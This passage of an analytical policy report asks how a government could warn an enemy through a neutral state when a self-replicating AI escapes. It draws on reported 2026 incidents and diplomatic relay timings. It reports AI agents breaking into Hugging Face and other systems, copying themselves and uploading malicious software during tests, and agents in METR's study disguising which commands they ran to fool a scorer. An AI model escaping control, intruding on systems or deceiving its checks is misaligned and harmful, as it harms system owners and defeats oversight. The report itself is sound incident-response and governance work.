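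The two companies discovered the connection almost by accident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI's alert came two days later, at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts from an OpenAI conference talk that Hugging Face had already cancelled the logins because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of OpenAI's software server and the outside account where the agents kept their files.

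Two friendly companies in open contact thus took four days from the public notice to see that they had the same problem. For most of that time, OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report. After its own alert, making the connection took only about a day. A direct line between A and B would have the same limitation, because neither government can report a problem before finding it.

The decisive step was comparing technical traces. OpenAI and Hugging Face could do this in an ordinary exchange between their security teams, but in the hypothetical case every question and answer would have to pass through C. A can reduce the number of messages by including the technical traces in its first one.

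A starts with an advantage over Hugging Face because its own company has records of the AI, but those records may not be entirely reliable. METR found that in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it examined, the agent had in places made it look as if it ran one command while running another. These cases were all small, and the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than human investigators. But the same trick could mislead someone trying to reconstruct where an AI has gone.

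Whose AI it is matters much more between enemies. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, imagines the same attack by a Chinese company's model and thinks it would have been an international crisis. In that case, for at least the four days after the public notice, American officials would have known that AI agents had broken into an American company, but not whether anyone had sent them.

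RAND's crisis exercises suggest how officials might use such days. In the scenario by Smith and colleagues, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players wanted to find out quickly who was responsible, because their response depended on it, and whether the attack was an accident. Many thought the government would need help from AI companies to analyse the system. The players leaned towards more aggressive action because they didn't know whether more attacks would follow. They learned that rogue AI agents were responsible when the scenario jumped ahead by about a week. The organisers wrote that week into the script, so it isn't evidence of how long an investigation would take.

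The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An early warning to B could arguably be another. B can search its servers for a spreading AI before A knows who built it, and A can name the developer later. Officials in A may still want to wait, because a false alarm would make B less likely to believe the next message.

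### Deciding to tell outsiders

The companies that discovered these incidents told the other organisations fairly quickly. OpenAI was in touch with Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and went public the next day. Anthropic identified its three cases on a Friday and notified the affected organisations on Monday, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account that Thursday. The companies were writing to customers, partners and strangers, none of whom were enemies.

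In the invented case, the news also has to travel from the company to A's leaders, probably through a cybersecurity agency and then the military, the intelligence services and the foreign ministry. Each may want to check the facts. In their RAND report on loss of control, Somani and colleagues found that AI companies don't agree on how to escalate risks, and that there are no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Governments and companies also have no common list of warning signs, and detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring.

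The company might therefore try to clean up quietly before it tells anyone. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and set up protected channels for employees to raise concerns. They also want developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. These measures would mainly help A's leaders learn of the escape sooner. The leaders would still have to decide whether to tell B, unless they had settled the criteria beforehand.

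### Why a government at war might stay silent

Incidents between companies provide little evidence about this decision, but a government has an obvious reason to hesitate, because a warning reveals weakness. B would learn that some of A's systems are compromised, that A's cyber specialists are busy and that A may soon have to disconnect networks. A general in B might see this as a good moment to attack.

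The warning could also reveal A's sources. If A knows about replicas in B because its spies have access to B's networks, a list of infected machines shows B which networks to secure. Sending only a fingerprint of the weights would reduce this risk.

The AI itself is harder to protect. Because every replica carries the weights, a warning that helps B find one also helps B obtain A's model. B could study the model, or remove its restrictions and use it in the war. If the escaped AI is one of A's most advanced systems, this risk may be the strongest reason to stay silent. The risk matters much less if anyone can already download the model, as is true of those in most of the laboratory experiments.

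Finally, A would be admitting that an AI from one of its companies broke into B's computers. B could treat the admission as proof of an attack and retaliate, or use it for propaganda. Some officials in A might even hope the AI will harm B more than A.

### What silence costs

A's secret may not last. If the replicas keep multiplying, B will probably find one on its own and get the weights anyway. B would also have reason to believe that A attacked it, especially if it later learns that A had known for days. A would have lost most of what it hoped to protect and the chance to explain the accident first.

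Waiting still makes sense if A has a good chance of removing every replica by itself. Suppose that A can either warn B now or spend one day trying to contain the AI alone, and that it will have to warn B anyway if this fails. Waiting is the better choice if

*p* × *K* > (1 − *p*) × *N* × (*g* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance that A succeeds alone, *N* is the current number of replicas, and *g* is the factor by which they multiply in a day. *K* is the number of extra replicas A would accept to avoid revealing the secret. The left side is what A can expect to gain by waiting, and the right side is the extra growth it can expect if it fails.

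Suppose there are 10 replicas and A has a 20% chance of success. With a doubling time of six hours, the replicas multiply by 16 in a day, so waiting a day is justified only if the secret is worth more than 600 extra replicas. With a doubling time of four days, it only has to be worth about 8. The formula leaves out the harm to A's credibility if B discovers the AI first, and officials couldn't measure *K* with any precision. It still shows that A should estimate the doubling time before it argues about secrecy. If the AI is slow, it adds few replicas during a day spent checking the facts. If replicas are already running in B, beyond A's reach, A's chance of success, *p*, is close to zero.

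The events of July also provide some evidence that a warning helps others notice their own incidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests two days later. Anthropic found signs of trouble on the first day of the review and had identified three incidents by the second, although the earliest was months old. Meta also reported after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

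The earlier notice from Hugging Face had much less effect on OpenAI, which only asked whether its data was safe. This was probably partly because the notice described an attack by an unknown AI, whereas OpenAI's disclosure pointed other developers to the records of their own hacking tests. A warning to B would also work better if it named a place to start searching. But B, unlike Anthropic, would have reason to suspect a trick.

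### Delays in the invented case

The following values cover the time from hour zero until A decides to send a message. They are rough, and the decision times are mostly guesswork because the known cases involve companies rather than governments at war.

| Step in A | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | 1 hour | 48 hours | 276 hours |
| Establishing that it is an AI, and whose | 1 hour | 24 hours | 96 hours |
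| Deciding to tell B | 4 hours | 48 hours | 168 hours |
| Total | 6 hours | 120 hours (5 days) | 540 hours (22.5 days) |

The low values are for a case in which an automatic alert reaches someone who takes it seriously, and A's leaders are available and already inclined to warn B. The technical steps can happen that fast. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and the site's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it, so even a fast reaction may come after the first spread.

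The middle column's time for noticing is close to the 46 hours between the first command on Hugging Face's servers and the last recorded action. OpenAI took about a day after its alert to make the connection with Hugging Face. The two days for the decision are within the range of times the companies took to send notifications, but this is probably optimistic for a government that has to warn an enemy.

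The high column uses OpenAI's 276 hours, the four days between Hugging Face's notice and the discovery of the connection, and a week of argument within A's government. Anthropic's cases show that longer delays are possible, but they are less likely for an AI that keeps spreading.

With a doubling time of four days, there would be one replica at the end of the low case, two or three in the middle case and about 50 in the high case. At the Toronto worm's average pace, the numbers would be one, nine and about 19,000, if that many suitable machines existed. A doubling time of six hours would give two replicas in the low case, but in the middle case the AI would have time for 20 doublings and would probably run out of machines before A wrote to B. Somebody would presumably notice such a fast AI sooner than in the middle case, but the 72 hours allowed there for identifying it and deciding to warn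 B would still be enough for 12 doublings. A could shorten those 72 hours without help from B or C.

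## How long a message through a neutral state takes

Once A's leaders decide to warn B, their message goes to C's embassy in A, then to C's embassy in B, and then to B's foreign ministry, which has to find someone who can get machines disconnected. One message that Iran gave to Swiss diplomats reached the American president five minutes later, but others between the same two countries took days. A page of text now crosses the world in seconds, so almost all of the delay, and of the variation in it, comes from the time people take to write the message, carry it, check it and find the right reader.

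### The steps of a relay

A's officials first have to agree on the wording. The intelligence services and the military may want to remove details that reveal A's sources or weaknesses. A short text can easily take longer to approve than to deliver. Press accounts of real relays usually give the time from when the sender hands over the message, so most of the times below exclude approval.

C's diplomats then encrypt the text and send it to their colleagues in B. Two enemies would struggle to do this directly because, as *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020) explains, both ends of an encrypted link need the same algorithms, and governments don't like to share theirs. A neutral state can do it because its own staff work at both ends. The Swiss have a secure network linking their embassies in Tehran and Washington to the foreign ministry in Bern, with an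 encrypted fax machine in a sealed room in Tehran. Only the most senior officials hold the key cards, so one of them has to be available. The same article mentions a Swiss broadcaster's report that the manufacturer Omnisec sold less secure devices even to Swiss federal agencies, so A should allow for the possibility that another government might read its warning.

In B, an ambassador or a deputy takes the message to the foreign ministry, which may mean getting an appointment and driving across a city under attack. Delivery by hand is slow, but it is strong evidence that the message is genuine, because the ministry knows the diplomat. Such evidence matters more than usual when the emergency is an AI that breaks into computers. If a warning arrived only by email or chat, B would have to consider whether the AI had written it.

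Somebody then translates the text if necessary, and the foreign ministry passes it to an official who can act. If A needs an answer, B has to decide, draft a reply and send it back the same way.

### The Swiss channel in January 2020

American missiles killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani at Baghdad airport at 1:17 a.m. Tehran time on Friday 3 January 2020. *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis* (Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon, 2020) reports that the United States sent its first note, urging Iran not to escalate, as soon as it had confirmed his death. The US faxed the note to the Swiss embassy in Tehran, and the ambassador, Markus Leitner, took it to Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, early that morning. If "early" means before eight o'clock, Zarif had the message less than seven hours after the strike, including the time Washington took to confirm the death.

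*How Trump Pushed U.S. and Iran to the Brink of War* (Baker, Bergman and colleagues, 2020) reports that Leitner went back to the ministry at the end of the day for Iran's response, which would put the reply roughly 17 hours after the strike. Accounts of the messenger differ slightly, as the Swiss foreign ministry's statement, reprinted by Navy Times, describes a chargé d'affaires (a diplomat standing in for the ambassador). In either account, Iran gave a first answer within a day.

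That first answer wasn't very useful. Zarif reacted angrily and called the American secretary of state a bully. Two days later he telephoned the Swiss ambassador with another message for Washington, which American officials described to Hinshaw and colleagues as more restrained. A warning about an AI could get a similar reception, and A might then have a reply within a day but no cooperation until the third day.

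The fastest message went the other way, from Iran to the United States. At about 5:30 p.m. in Washington on Tuesday 7 January, or 2 a.m. on Wednesday in Tehran, the Americans detected missiles heading for bases in Iraq that housed their troops. The barrage lasted about an hour. Iran then told the Swiss that its retaliation was over. The Swiss embassy in Tehran faxed the message to the Swiss embassy in Washington, which passed it on to Brian Hook, the American special representative for Iran. Baker and colleagues report that Hook had it two minutes after the Iranians handed it over, and that President Trump and his secretary of state saw it within five.

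Five minutes is a good estimate of how long the Swiss system takes to pass a message when everyone is ready. The Swiss had been carrying messages for days, and somebody in the embassy was evidently working in the middle of the night. In Washington it was still evening, and the president and his advisers had gathered to follow the attack. The message was also short and easy to understand. But the five minutes don't include the time Iran needed to decide on and write the message, which it could have done before firing.

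### Moscow and Washington in 1962

Even a direct route can be slower than this. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter through the American embassy in Moscow. According to the State Department's copy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a messenger brought the letter to the embassy at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October, and the embassy dated its telegram with the translation 7 p.m. The State Department passed the letter to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead, so the letter took 11 hours and 32 minutes to get from the embassy to the White House.

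The embassy spent a little over two and a quarter hours of that translating the letter and preparing the telegram. Coding, sending, decoding and forwarding it took the other nine and a quarter. Modern equipment has eliminated nearly all of the time spent on those later steps, but translation time still depends on length. The letter was about 3,000 words long, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013), so at the embassy's pace a 300-word warning would take about 14 minutes to translate and prepare. In the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy estimates that translating, coding, deciphering and delivering a letter could take up to 24 hours.

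By the time a letter arrived, its sender might have changed his mind. Plokhy describes how Khrushchev demanded more in a second message only hours after Kennedy and his advisers received the first. Kennedy's answer left Washington at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October, almost 23 hours after the first letter reached the White House. A warning about an AI can go out of date in the same way, so each message should include the time when A last checked the facts in it.

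Kennedy and Khrushchev communicated faster by also making their messages public. In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), Kennedy told the US embassy in Moscow that the text had also gone to the Soviet embassy in Washington and to the press. The next day he answered a radio broadcast by Khrushchev before receiving the official text. The White House released his answer at 4:35 p.m., 28 minutes before the time on the telegram that carried it to Moscow (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). The slow exchange of letters led the two countries to set up a hotline in 1963.

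A could also publish its warning, which would reach B and every third country at once. But B might dismiss it as propaganda, and replicas with internet access could read it too. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a general warning and send the technical signs through C.

### Messages in the 2026 war

The American and Israeli air war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Two days later, the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) said its channel was available to both sides (Reuters, *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says*, 2026). On 11 March, the FDFA (2026) closed the embassy in Tehran because it could no longer guarantee the safety of its staff, and the ambassador and the last five Swiss employees left by land. A team of four returned about six weeks later, according to the Swiss government's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026). The FDFA (2025) had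 also closed the embassy during the fighting of June 2025.

Switzerland kept the channel open from outside Iran during both closures, but its diplomats could no longer hand-deliver messages to the ministry. In the invented case, C's embassy in B could likewise be empty when A needs it. C would then depend on telephones and networks in B, but the war may have damaged some of them, and B may have disconnected others to stop the AI.

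Pakistan carried many of the messages that led to the ceasefire of April 2026. Its officials used WhatsApp with the Iranians and Signal with the Americans, and mostly bypassed the embassies in Islamabad. An analyst in TRT World's *With WhatsApp and Signal, Pakistan delivered Iran-US ceasefire through deft backroom dealmaking* says this saved time. The sequence below, in Washington time, combines Axios' *How Iran's supreme leader reached a truce with Trump* (2026) with the clock times from Pager, Rogers and Fassihi's *Inside the White House scramble for a ceasefire deal with Iran*.

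| 6–7 April 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday morning | The American envoy rejects a counter-proposal that has just arrived from Iran |
| Monday, during the day | Pakistani mediators pass new drafts back and forth |
| Monday night | The United States approves a proposal for a two-week ceasefire |
| Tuesday, about noon | The two sides are close to agreement |
| About 3 p.m. | Pakistan's prime minister publishes the terms |
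| Shortly after 5 p.m. | Pakistan's army chief tells Trump by telephone that Iran has agreed |
| 6:32 p.m. | Trump announces the ceasefire |
| About 6:47 p.m. | American forces receive the order to stand down |

The telephone call on Tuesday came somewhere between 17 and 21 hours after the American approval on Monday night, although each chat message arrived almost instantly. Part of the delay came from bargaining, which a simple warning doesn't require, and part came from reaching Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. He was hiding from Israeli assassination attempts and communicated mainly through runners who carried notes. According to Axios, all major decisions on those two days went through him.

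The channel also came close to shutting down that Tuesday. That morning Trump publicly threatened that "a whole civilization" would die that night. Less than 30 minutes later, Iran told Egypt that it had cut off direct communications with the American negotiators, according to Arab officials in an account published by To Vima. Pager and colleagues report that Iran also told Pakistan it would stop exchanging messages with Washington, although people involved in the talks denied to Axios that Iran had broken them off. If A had needed to send a warning about an AI that morning, the warning might have gone unread regardless of its content. A and C would benefit from keeping such warnings separate from the threats and offers of the war.

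Replies slowed after the ceasefire. With hours left before it expired, Iran had still not answered a list of American points, and the vice president's plane was waiting to take him to Pakistan (ABC News, 2026). Axios' *Trump gives Iran days to end power struggle, return to peace talks* (2026) reports that American officials blamed a split between Iran's negotiators and its military, neither of which could reach Khamenei. In early May another response took more than ten days.

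Khamenei remained difficult to reach. *Iran's Supreme Leader Is Holed Up in Undisclosed Location, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a "labyrinth of couriers" between him and his own government. An American official quoted in IBTimes UK's *Where Is Mojtaba Khamenei Now?* says that all the information Khamenei receives is out of date. These accounts come from his enemies, and Iran may also have had tactical reasons to keep Washington waiting.

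### Finding someone who can act

In mid-May the Americans no longer knew whether Iran's negotiators spoke for the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful part of its armed forces. The usual mediators couldn't reach the Guards' commander, Ahmad Vahidi. Axios' *Inside Trump's secret backchannel to Iran's Revolutionary Guard* (2026) reports that the American director of national intelligence phoned Nechirvan Barzani, the president of Iraq's Kurdistan region, around 10 May. Barzani had studied in Tehran, speaks Farsi and knew many senior people in the Guards. He insisted on speaking to Vahidi directly. On 14 May a Guards officer brought an encrypted phone to Barzani's office, and Vahidi confirmed that he supported the negotiators. Barzani called Washington straight afterwards.

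Arranging the conversation took almost all of the four days, since the question and the answer would each fit in a sentence and the call to Washington followed at once. The war had made such contacts harder to find. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *The back channel diplomacy behind Trump's U-turn* (2026), four foreign ministers met in Riyadh in March to look for a way out of the war but had nobody in Iran to negotiate with, because Israel had killed the country's national security chief earlier that week. Egyptian intelligence officers eventually opened a channel to the Revolutionary Guards.

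A message can also arrive on time and fail to influence the people who matter. On Sunday 3 May an American official privately told Iran about an operation to guide ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and warned it not to interfere. The American defence secretary called the operation defensive. Iran attacked American warships and commercial vessels on Monday anyway, according to Axios' *White House gave Iran private message before new Hormuz operation* (2026). The defence secretary suggested that the Guards sometimes go further than the negotiators would like. But Iran's leaders may equally have read the warning and agreed to attack.

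In the invented case, B's foreign ministry probably can't order a hosting company or a military network to disconnect anything, so it has to pass the message to an agency that can. If that agency doesn't need permission from a supreme leader in hiding, it may be easier to reach than he is. But a foreign ministry official on duty at night may not know which agency to contact. A could help by naming the intended recipient at the top of the message.

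### Technical content

Diplomats mostly carry short political texts, but A's warning would also contain a fingerprint of the weights file, often 64 characters long, and perhaps a list of several hundred network addresses. If the warning arrives by fax, someone in B has to type these into a search tool or scan the page without a mistake. Sending a data file over C's network would avoid this. But if the ambassador then brings the file to the ministry on a memory stick, B's security staff will hesitate to plug in a device carrying a file from the enemy. They would need an isolated computer to open it, which shouldn't take long if one is available.

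Answering B's questions takes longer than typing the message. C's ambassador can't explain whether the fingerprint still works after a replica has compressed its weights, or whether it is safe to restart an infected server, so B has to send such questions back to A. If each trip takes eight hours, one question and its answer take 16 hours, plus the time A's engineers need to reply. A can avoid some of this delay by having its engineers include answers to likely questions in the first message, and a fixed message form would make it harder to leave out something important. A could also offer a telephone call between specialists, connected by C, though B may refuse.

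### When a neutral state is quicker than a direct call

Going through C adds a step, but enemies often accept a third party's message sooner than a direct call. Hinshaw and colleagues report that Trump once gave the Swiss a telephone number for the Iranians and said he would like them to call him, but Tehran kept speaking through the Swiss. Former Swiss ambassadors told Hinshaw's team that both sides prefer this channel because they trust that a message will stay confidential, arrive quickly and reach only its intended readers. Officials may also have a personal reason, since taking a call from the enemy in wartime risks making them look like traitors, while receiving the Swiss ambassador is a normal part of their job.

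A third state can also make a proposal that neither enemy wants to be seen accepting from the other. Pakistan suggested the two-week length of the April ceasefire. According to a Pakistani source in GDN Online's *Talks were almost dead*, both sides had already agreed in principle when Pakistan's prime minister publicly asked them to stop fighting. Trump later said he had agreed "as a favor to Pakistan" (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal*, 2026). C could likewise propose joint steps against the AI in its own name, such as A and B cutting a shared network link at a certain minute.

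An ally of the recipient can also carry the message instead of a neutral state. On 8 June 2026, Israel was preparing its largest attack on Iran since April. According to Trump, Iran told his administration that morning that it would stop firing and asked him to tell Israel to stop as well. Axios' *How Israel and Iran nearly pulled Trump back to war* (2026) reports that he telephoned the Israeli prime minister, who then cancelled the strikes planned for that day. The United States was Israel's closest ally and had fought in the same war, so its call had more influence than a Swiss one would have had. If B has a powerful ally that also talks to A, A might reach B faster through that ally than through C.

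But such messengers have their own interests. Pakistan has a defence pact with Saudi Arabia, and during the April talks it had to tell Iran it was angry about an Iranian strike on a Saudi petrochemical plant. Welti, who favours a Swiss role, points out that Pakistan bombed Iranian territory in January 2024, and doubts that either side fully trusts it. In August some regional sources told Axios that Pakistan was describing the talks more optimistically than they deserved, to create momentum. Such optimism may help a negotiation, but a messenger who understated the number of infected servers to keep B calm would do real damage.

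### Relay times in the invented case

The known times range widely, and some of them measure different things:

| Message | Route | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's message after its missile attack, 2020 | Switzerland | Handover in Tehran to Trump | 5 minutes |
| First American message, 2020 | Switzerland | Strike to delivery in Tehran | Probably under 7 hours |
| Khrushchev's letter, 1962 | Direct | Handover in Moscow to the White House | 11.5 hours |
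| Ceasefire proposal, April 2026 | Pakistan | American approval to Iran's agreement | About 17–21 hours |
| Question to the Guards' commander, May 2026 | Barzani | American request to answer | About 4 days |

The estimates below give the relay time for A's message to B, with and without a reply. The drafting times are guesses because none of these cases shows how long drafting takes.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
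|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and clearance in A | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 16 hours |
| Encryption, sending and receipt by C | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Delivery to B's foreign ministry | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Translation and checking that it is genuine | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Passage to someone who can act | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 48 hours |
| **One way** | **1 hour** | **8 hours** | **96 hours (4 days)** |
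| B's decision on a reply | 1 hour | 8 hours | 48 hours |
| Reply through C | 1 hour | 8 hours | 96 hours |
| **With a reply** | **3 hours** | **24 hours** | **240 hours (10 days)** |

In the low case, C's embassy is open, officials on both sides are awake and expecting messages, and B's foreign ministry knows whom to call. This case is slower than the record of January 2020 mainly because it includes drafting. The middle case resembles the first American message after the strike on Soleimani, with delivery at night and a few hours before and after it. In the high case, C has closed its embassy in B and has to find another way to get the message to B, and the right official is hard to reach. A ten-day wait for a reply would match Iran's silence in early May.

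If the AI spreads at the Toronto worm's average pace and A takes the middle estimate of five days to decide on a warning, there would be about nine replicas by then. There would be about ten when B reads the message if the relay takes eight hours, and about 51 if the relay takes four days. If A waited 24 hours for B's reply, the number would rise to about 14.

With a doubling time of six hours, the relay matters only if A has acted quickly. If A decides to write six hours after hour zero, there are two replicas when it decides, about five when B reads the message eight hours later, and 32 when B's answer reaches A 24 hours after the decision. A should therefore send the warning and the technical signs at once, and use a separate message to ask for B's consent to joint steps. B can then start searching its own servers while the two governments discuss the rest.

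## Agreeing procedures in advance

In the middle estimate for the invented case, A's leaders need 48 hours to decide whether to warn B, and their officials need another three hours to write and clear the text. Before any AI escapes, A and B could settle many of the questions that cause this delay, such as what counts as an emergency and what a warning should contain. A pre-agreed procedure is a set of triggers, message forms and first steps that both sides have accepted. It saves time on drafting, clearance and arguing over terms. It doesn't help anyone notice the escape, and it can't make an unwilling government comply.

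*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes a meeting in Venice in September 2024 at which computer scientists and policy experts proposed international agreements on incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. Two years later, the United States and China discussed a notification system for AI incidents, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The two countries agreed on a channel within days, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

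Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that improvising everything during an AI crisis would probably take too long. They recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements, in which states would settle the scope and main obligations in calm times and add modules that officials can fit to the actual crisis. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments were willing to adopt it. That draft shortened a negotiation among states at peace, so it is only weak evidence that a prepared text would save hours in a negotiation between enemies.

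### Choosing a trigger

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Officials go through them in order, then escalate, send an alert or do nothing.

| Criterion | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Yes, and low confidence would not end the assessment |
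| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Yes, because the framework excludes no sector |
| 3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation? | Yes, once the company cannot shut down the replica |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Possibly, if a related incident happened in the past 30 to 90 days |
| 5. Has harm reached a severe level? | Probably not yet |
| 6. Does stopping cross-border spread require international coordination? | Yes, once there are replicas in B |
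| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | Unknown |
| 8. Was there a near miss that points to weak safeguards elsewhere? | Not needed here, and it would justify only an alert |

A would stop at the third criterion and escalate. Three things meet it: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, the escape of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. The weights condition applies only to models that would significantly help people misuse them. A small, freely downloadable model might not qualify, but a replica of it on a stranger's server would still meet the condition about lost control.

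A and B could use a trigger that an engineer can check, such as one confirmed replica on a machine that the developer doesn't control. A trigger that required harm would come too late. Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, for example, an escape of weights becomes a "critical safety incident" only when it has caused specified harm such as death or injury. Gomez and colleagues also warn against legal wording that nobody can test under time pressure.

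Not every proposal would trigger so early. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Three replicas on rented servers might not qualify, although Elmgren and Koh do want the channel to cover loss of control. They propose a three-tier framework for when governments use the channel and how it works in each case, building on an industry group's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

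China already grades emergencies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that its guidelines for generative AI use four levels of severity and ten categories of incident, with steps for prevention, early warning, response and recovery. They propose building on this system by making developers commit in advance to safety measures for each threshold of dangerous capability. The same if-then structure would suit two governments. Ten categories would give enemies a lot to argue about, though, so A and B might do better with three levels and one testable trigger for each:

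| Level | Trigger | First message | Steps on receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | An AI nearly escaped, or a new method of escape became known | In the next monthly exchange | None required |
| Alert | Signs of an escape, but no confirmed replica | Within 12 hours | Acknowledge and check logs |
| Emergency | A confirmed replica outside the developer's control | Within 2 hours | Acknowledge, search, isolate replicas and report the count |

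These deadlines are suggestions for the invented case. They run from the moment the responsible agency in A learns of the event.

### Who may declare an incident

The company in A has the logs but has the least incentive to report. Gomez and colleagues find this mismatch for most types of AI incident and conclude that reporting should be mandatory. Zhang and colleagues list reporting deadlines of 24 hours in California for incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York under a law that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

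Those deadlines cover only the company's report to its own authorities. In five days, an AI that doubles every six hours grows by a factor of about a million if it finds enough machines, while one that doubles every four days grows by a factor of only 2.4. A's domestic deadline therefore has to be much shorter than five days if the procedure is to help against a fast AI.

The company shouldn't write to B directly, since B couldn't tell whether the company spoke for the government. A named agency could declare the incident on the basis of the company's report. B needs an equivalent agency, because it may notice the incident first. C should also be able to declare an incident, as replicas might turn up on its servers before either enemy sees them.

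### What the first message contains

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) is a model for this. It lists what a state must report, including the time, place and nature of the accident, its assumed or established cause, the protective measures taken or planned, and how the release will probably develop. The state has to report only what it knows at the time, and must add to it at appropriate intervals. This is a sensible rule for AI too, because A would lose hours if it waited until it had counted every replica.

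A warning about an AI should also make clear whether the sender meant to cause the incident. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline on which the United States or China could describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A form could list the same three options as checkboxes.

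Here is an invented first message that C's ambassador could pass on without changing a word:

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Category | Emergency. An AI is copying itself outside its developer's control. A's government did not order this. The cause is under investigation. |
| 2. Time | The first known replica started on 3 March at 02:10 UTC. A last checked these facts on 5 March at 09:30 UTC. |
| 3. Affected networks | 14 known replicas: 9 in A, 3 in B, 2 in other countries. Estimated doubling time: 15 hours. The attached file gives the addresses in B and the fingerprint of the weights. |
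| 4. Defensive steps under way | A is disconnecting infected servers on its territory and blocking their traffic. A will not enter computers in B. |
| 5. Requested step | Search for the fingerprint, isolate confirmed replicas, and report their number and start times. |
| 6. Next message | 5 March at 15:30 UTC, through C, even if nothing has changed. |

The American embassy in Moscow, at its 1962 pace, would have needed six or seven minutes to translate and prepare this text. If the form already existed in both languages, translators would only have to translate the few words that change. Because the time of the next message is fixed, B also knows that something has gone wrong in A or with the relay if nothing arrives by 15:30.

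B can carry out the request in line 5 without trusting A, because searching for a fingerprint is harmless even if the warning is a trick. But if the AI is a model that anyone can download, the fingerprint will also match every lawful user's copy. A would then have to add another sign, such as the text of the AI's original instructions, and B would have to check each match before isolating the machine.

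The message leaves out the developer's name because questions of blame take time to settle. Wilkinson and colleagues count the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 among the reasons countries coordinated so poorly in the pandemic. Elmgren and Koh also want to keep attribution out of their channel. A and B could also adopt the European code's principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This wouldn't stop B from blaming A, but it would give A's lawyers one less reason to delay the message.

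### What each side does next

B should first acknowledge the message within an hour, which would mean only that an official on duty has read it. Even this can be difficult. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, argues that Chinese officials avoid talking to their American counterparts until China's leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Officials might be more willing to send an acknowledgement with fixed wording, since it commits the leadership to nothing. Which officials in B may then order the search depends on how authority has been delegated.

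After acknowledging the message, B searches its networks and reports a first count within, say, six hours. A uses the start times to correct its estimate of the doubling time. Both sides also promise not to treat the defensive steps in line 4 as preparations for an attack. That promise should cover only those steps, for a limited time. Otherwise, a government could pass off real preparations for an attack as a response to an AI emergency.

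The procedure therefore needs an end date. The promises that affect the war could lapse after 72 hours unless both sides renew them through C. A and B can keep sharing information for longer with little downside. Gomez and colleagues would link incidents that have the same technical cause and occur within about 30 days of each other. A and B could watch for dormant copies for the same period after removing the last known replica. If one started up again, they would reopen the old case instead of debating a new one.

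Between emergencies, C could pass a test message each way every month. Elmgren and Koh recommend regular non-emergency exchanges to keep a channel working. The tests would reveal problems before an emergency, such as a contact who had changed jobs or an attached file that B's staff couldn't open.

### How well states keep notification rules

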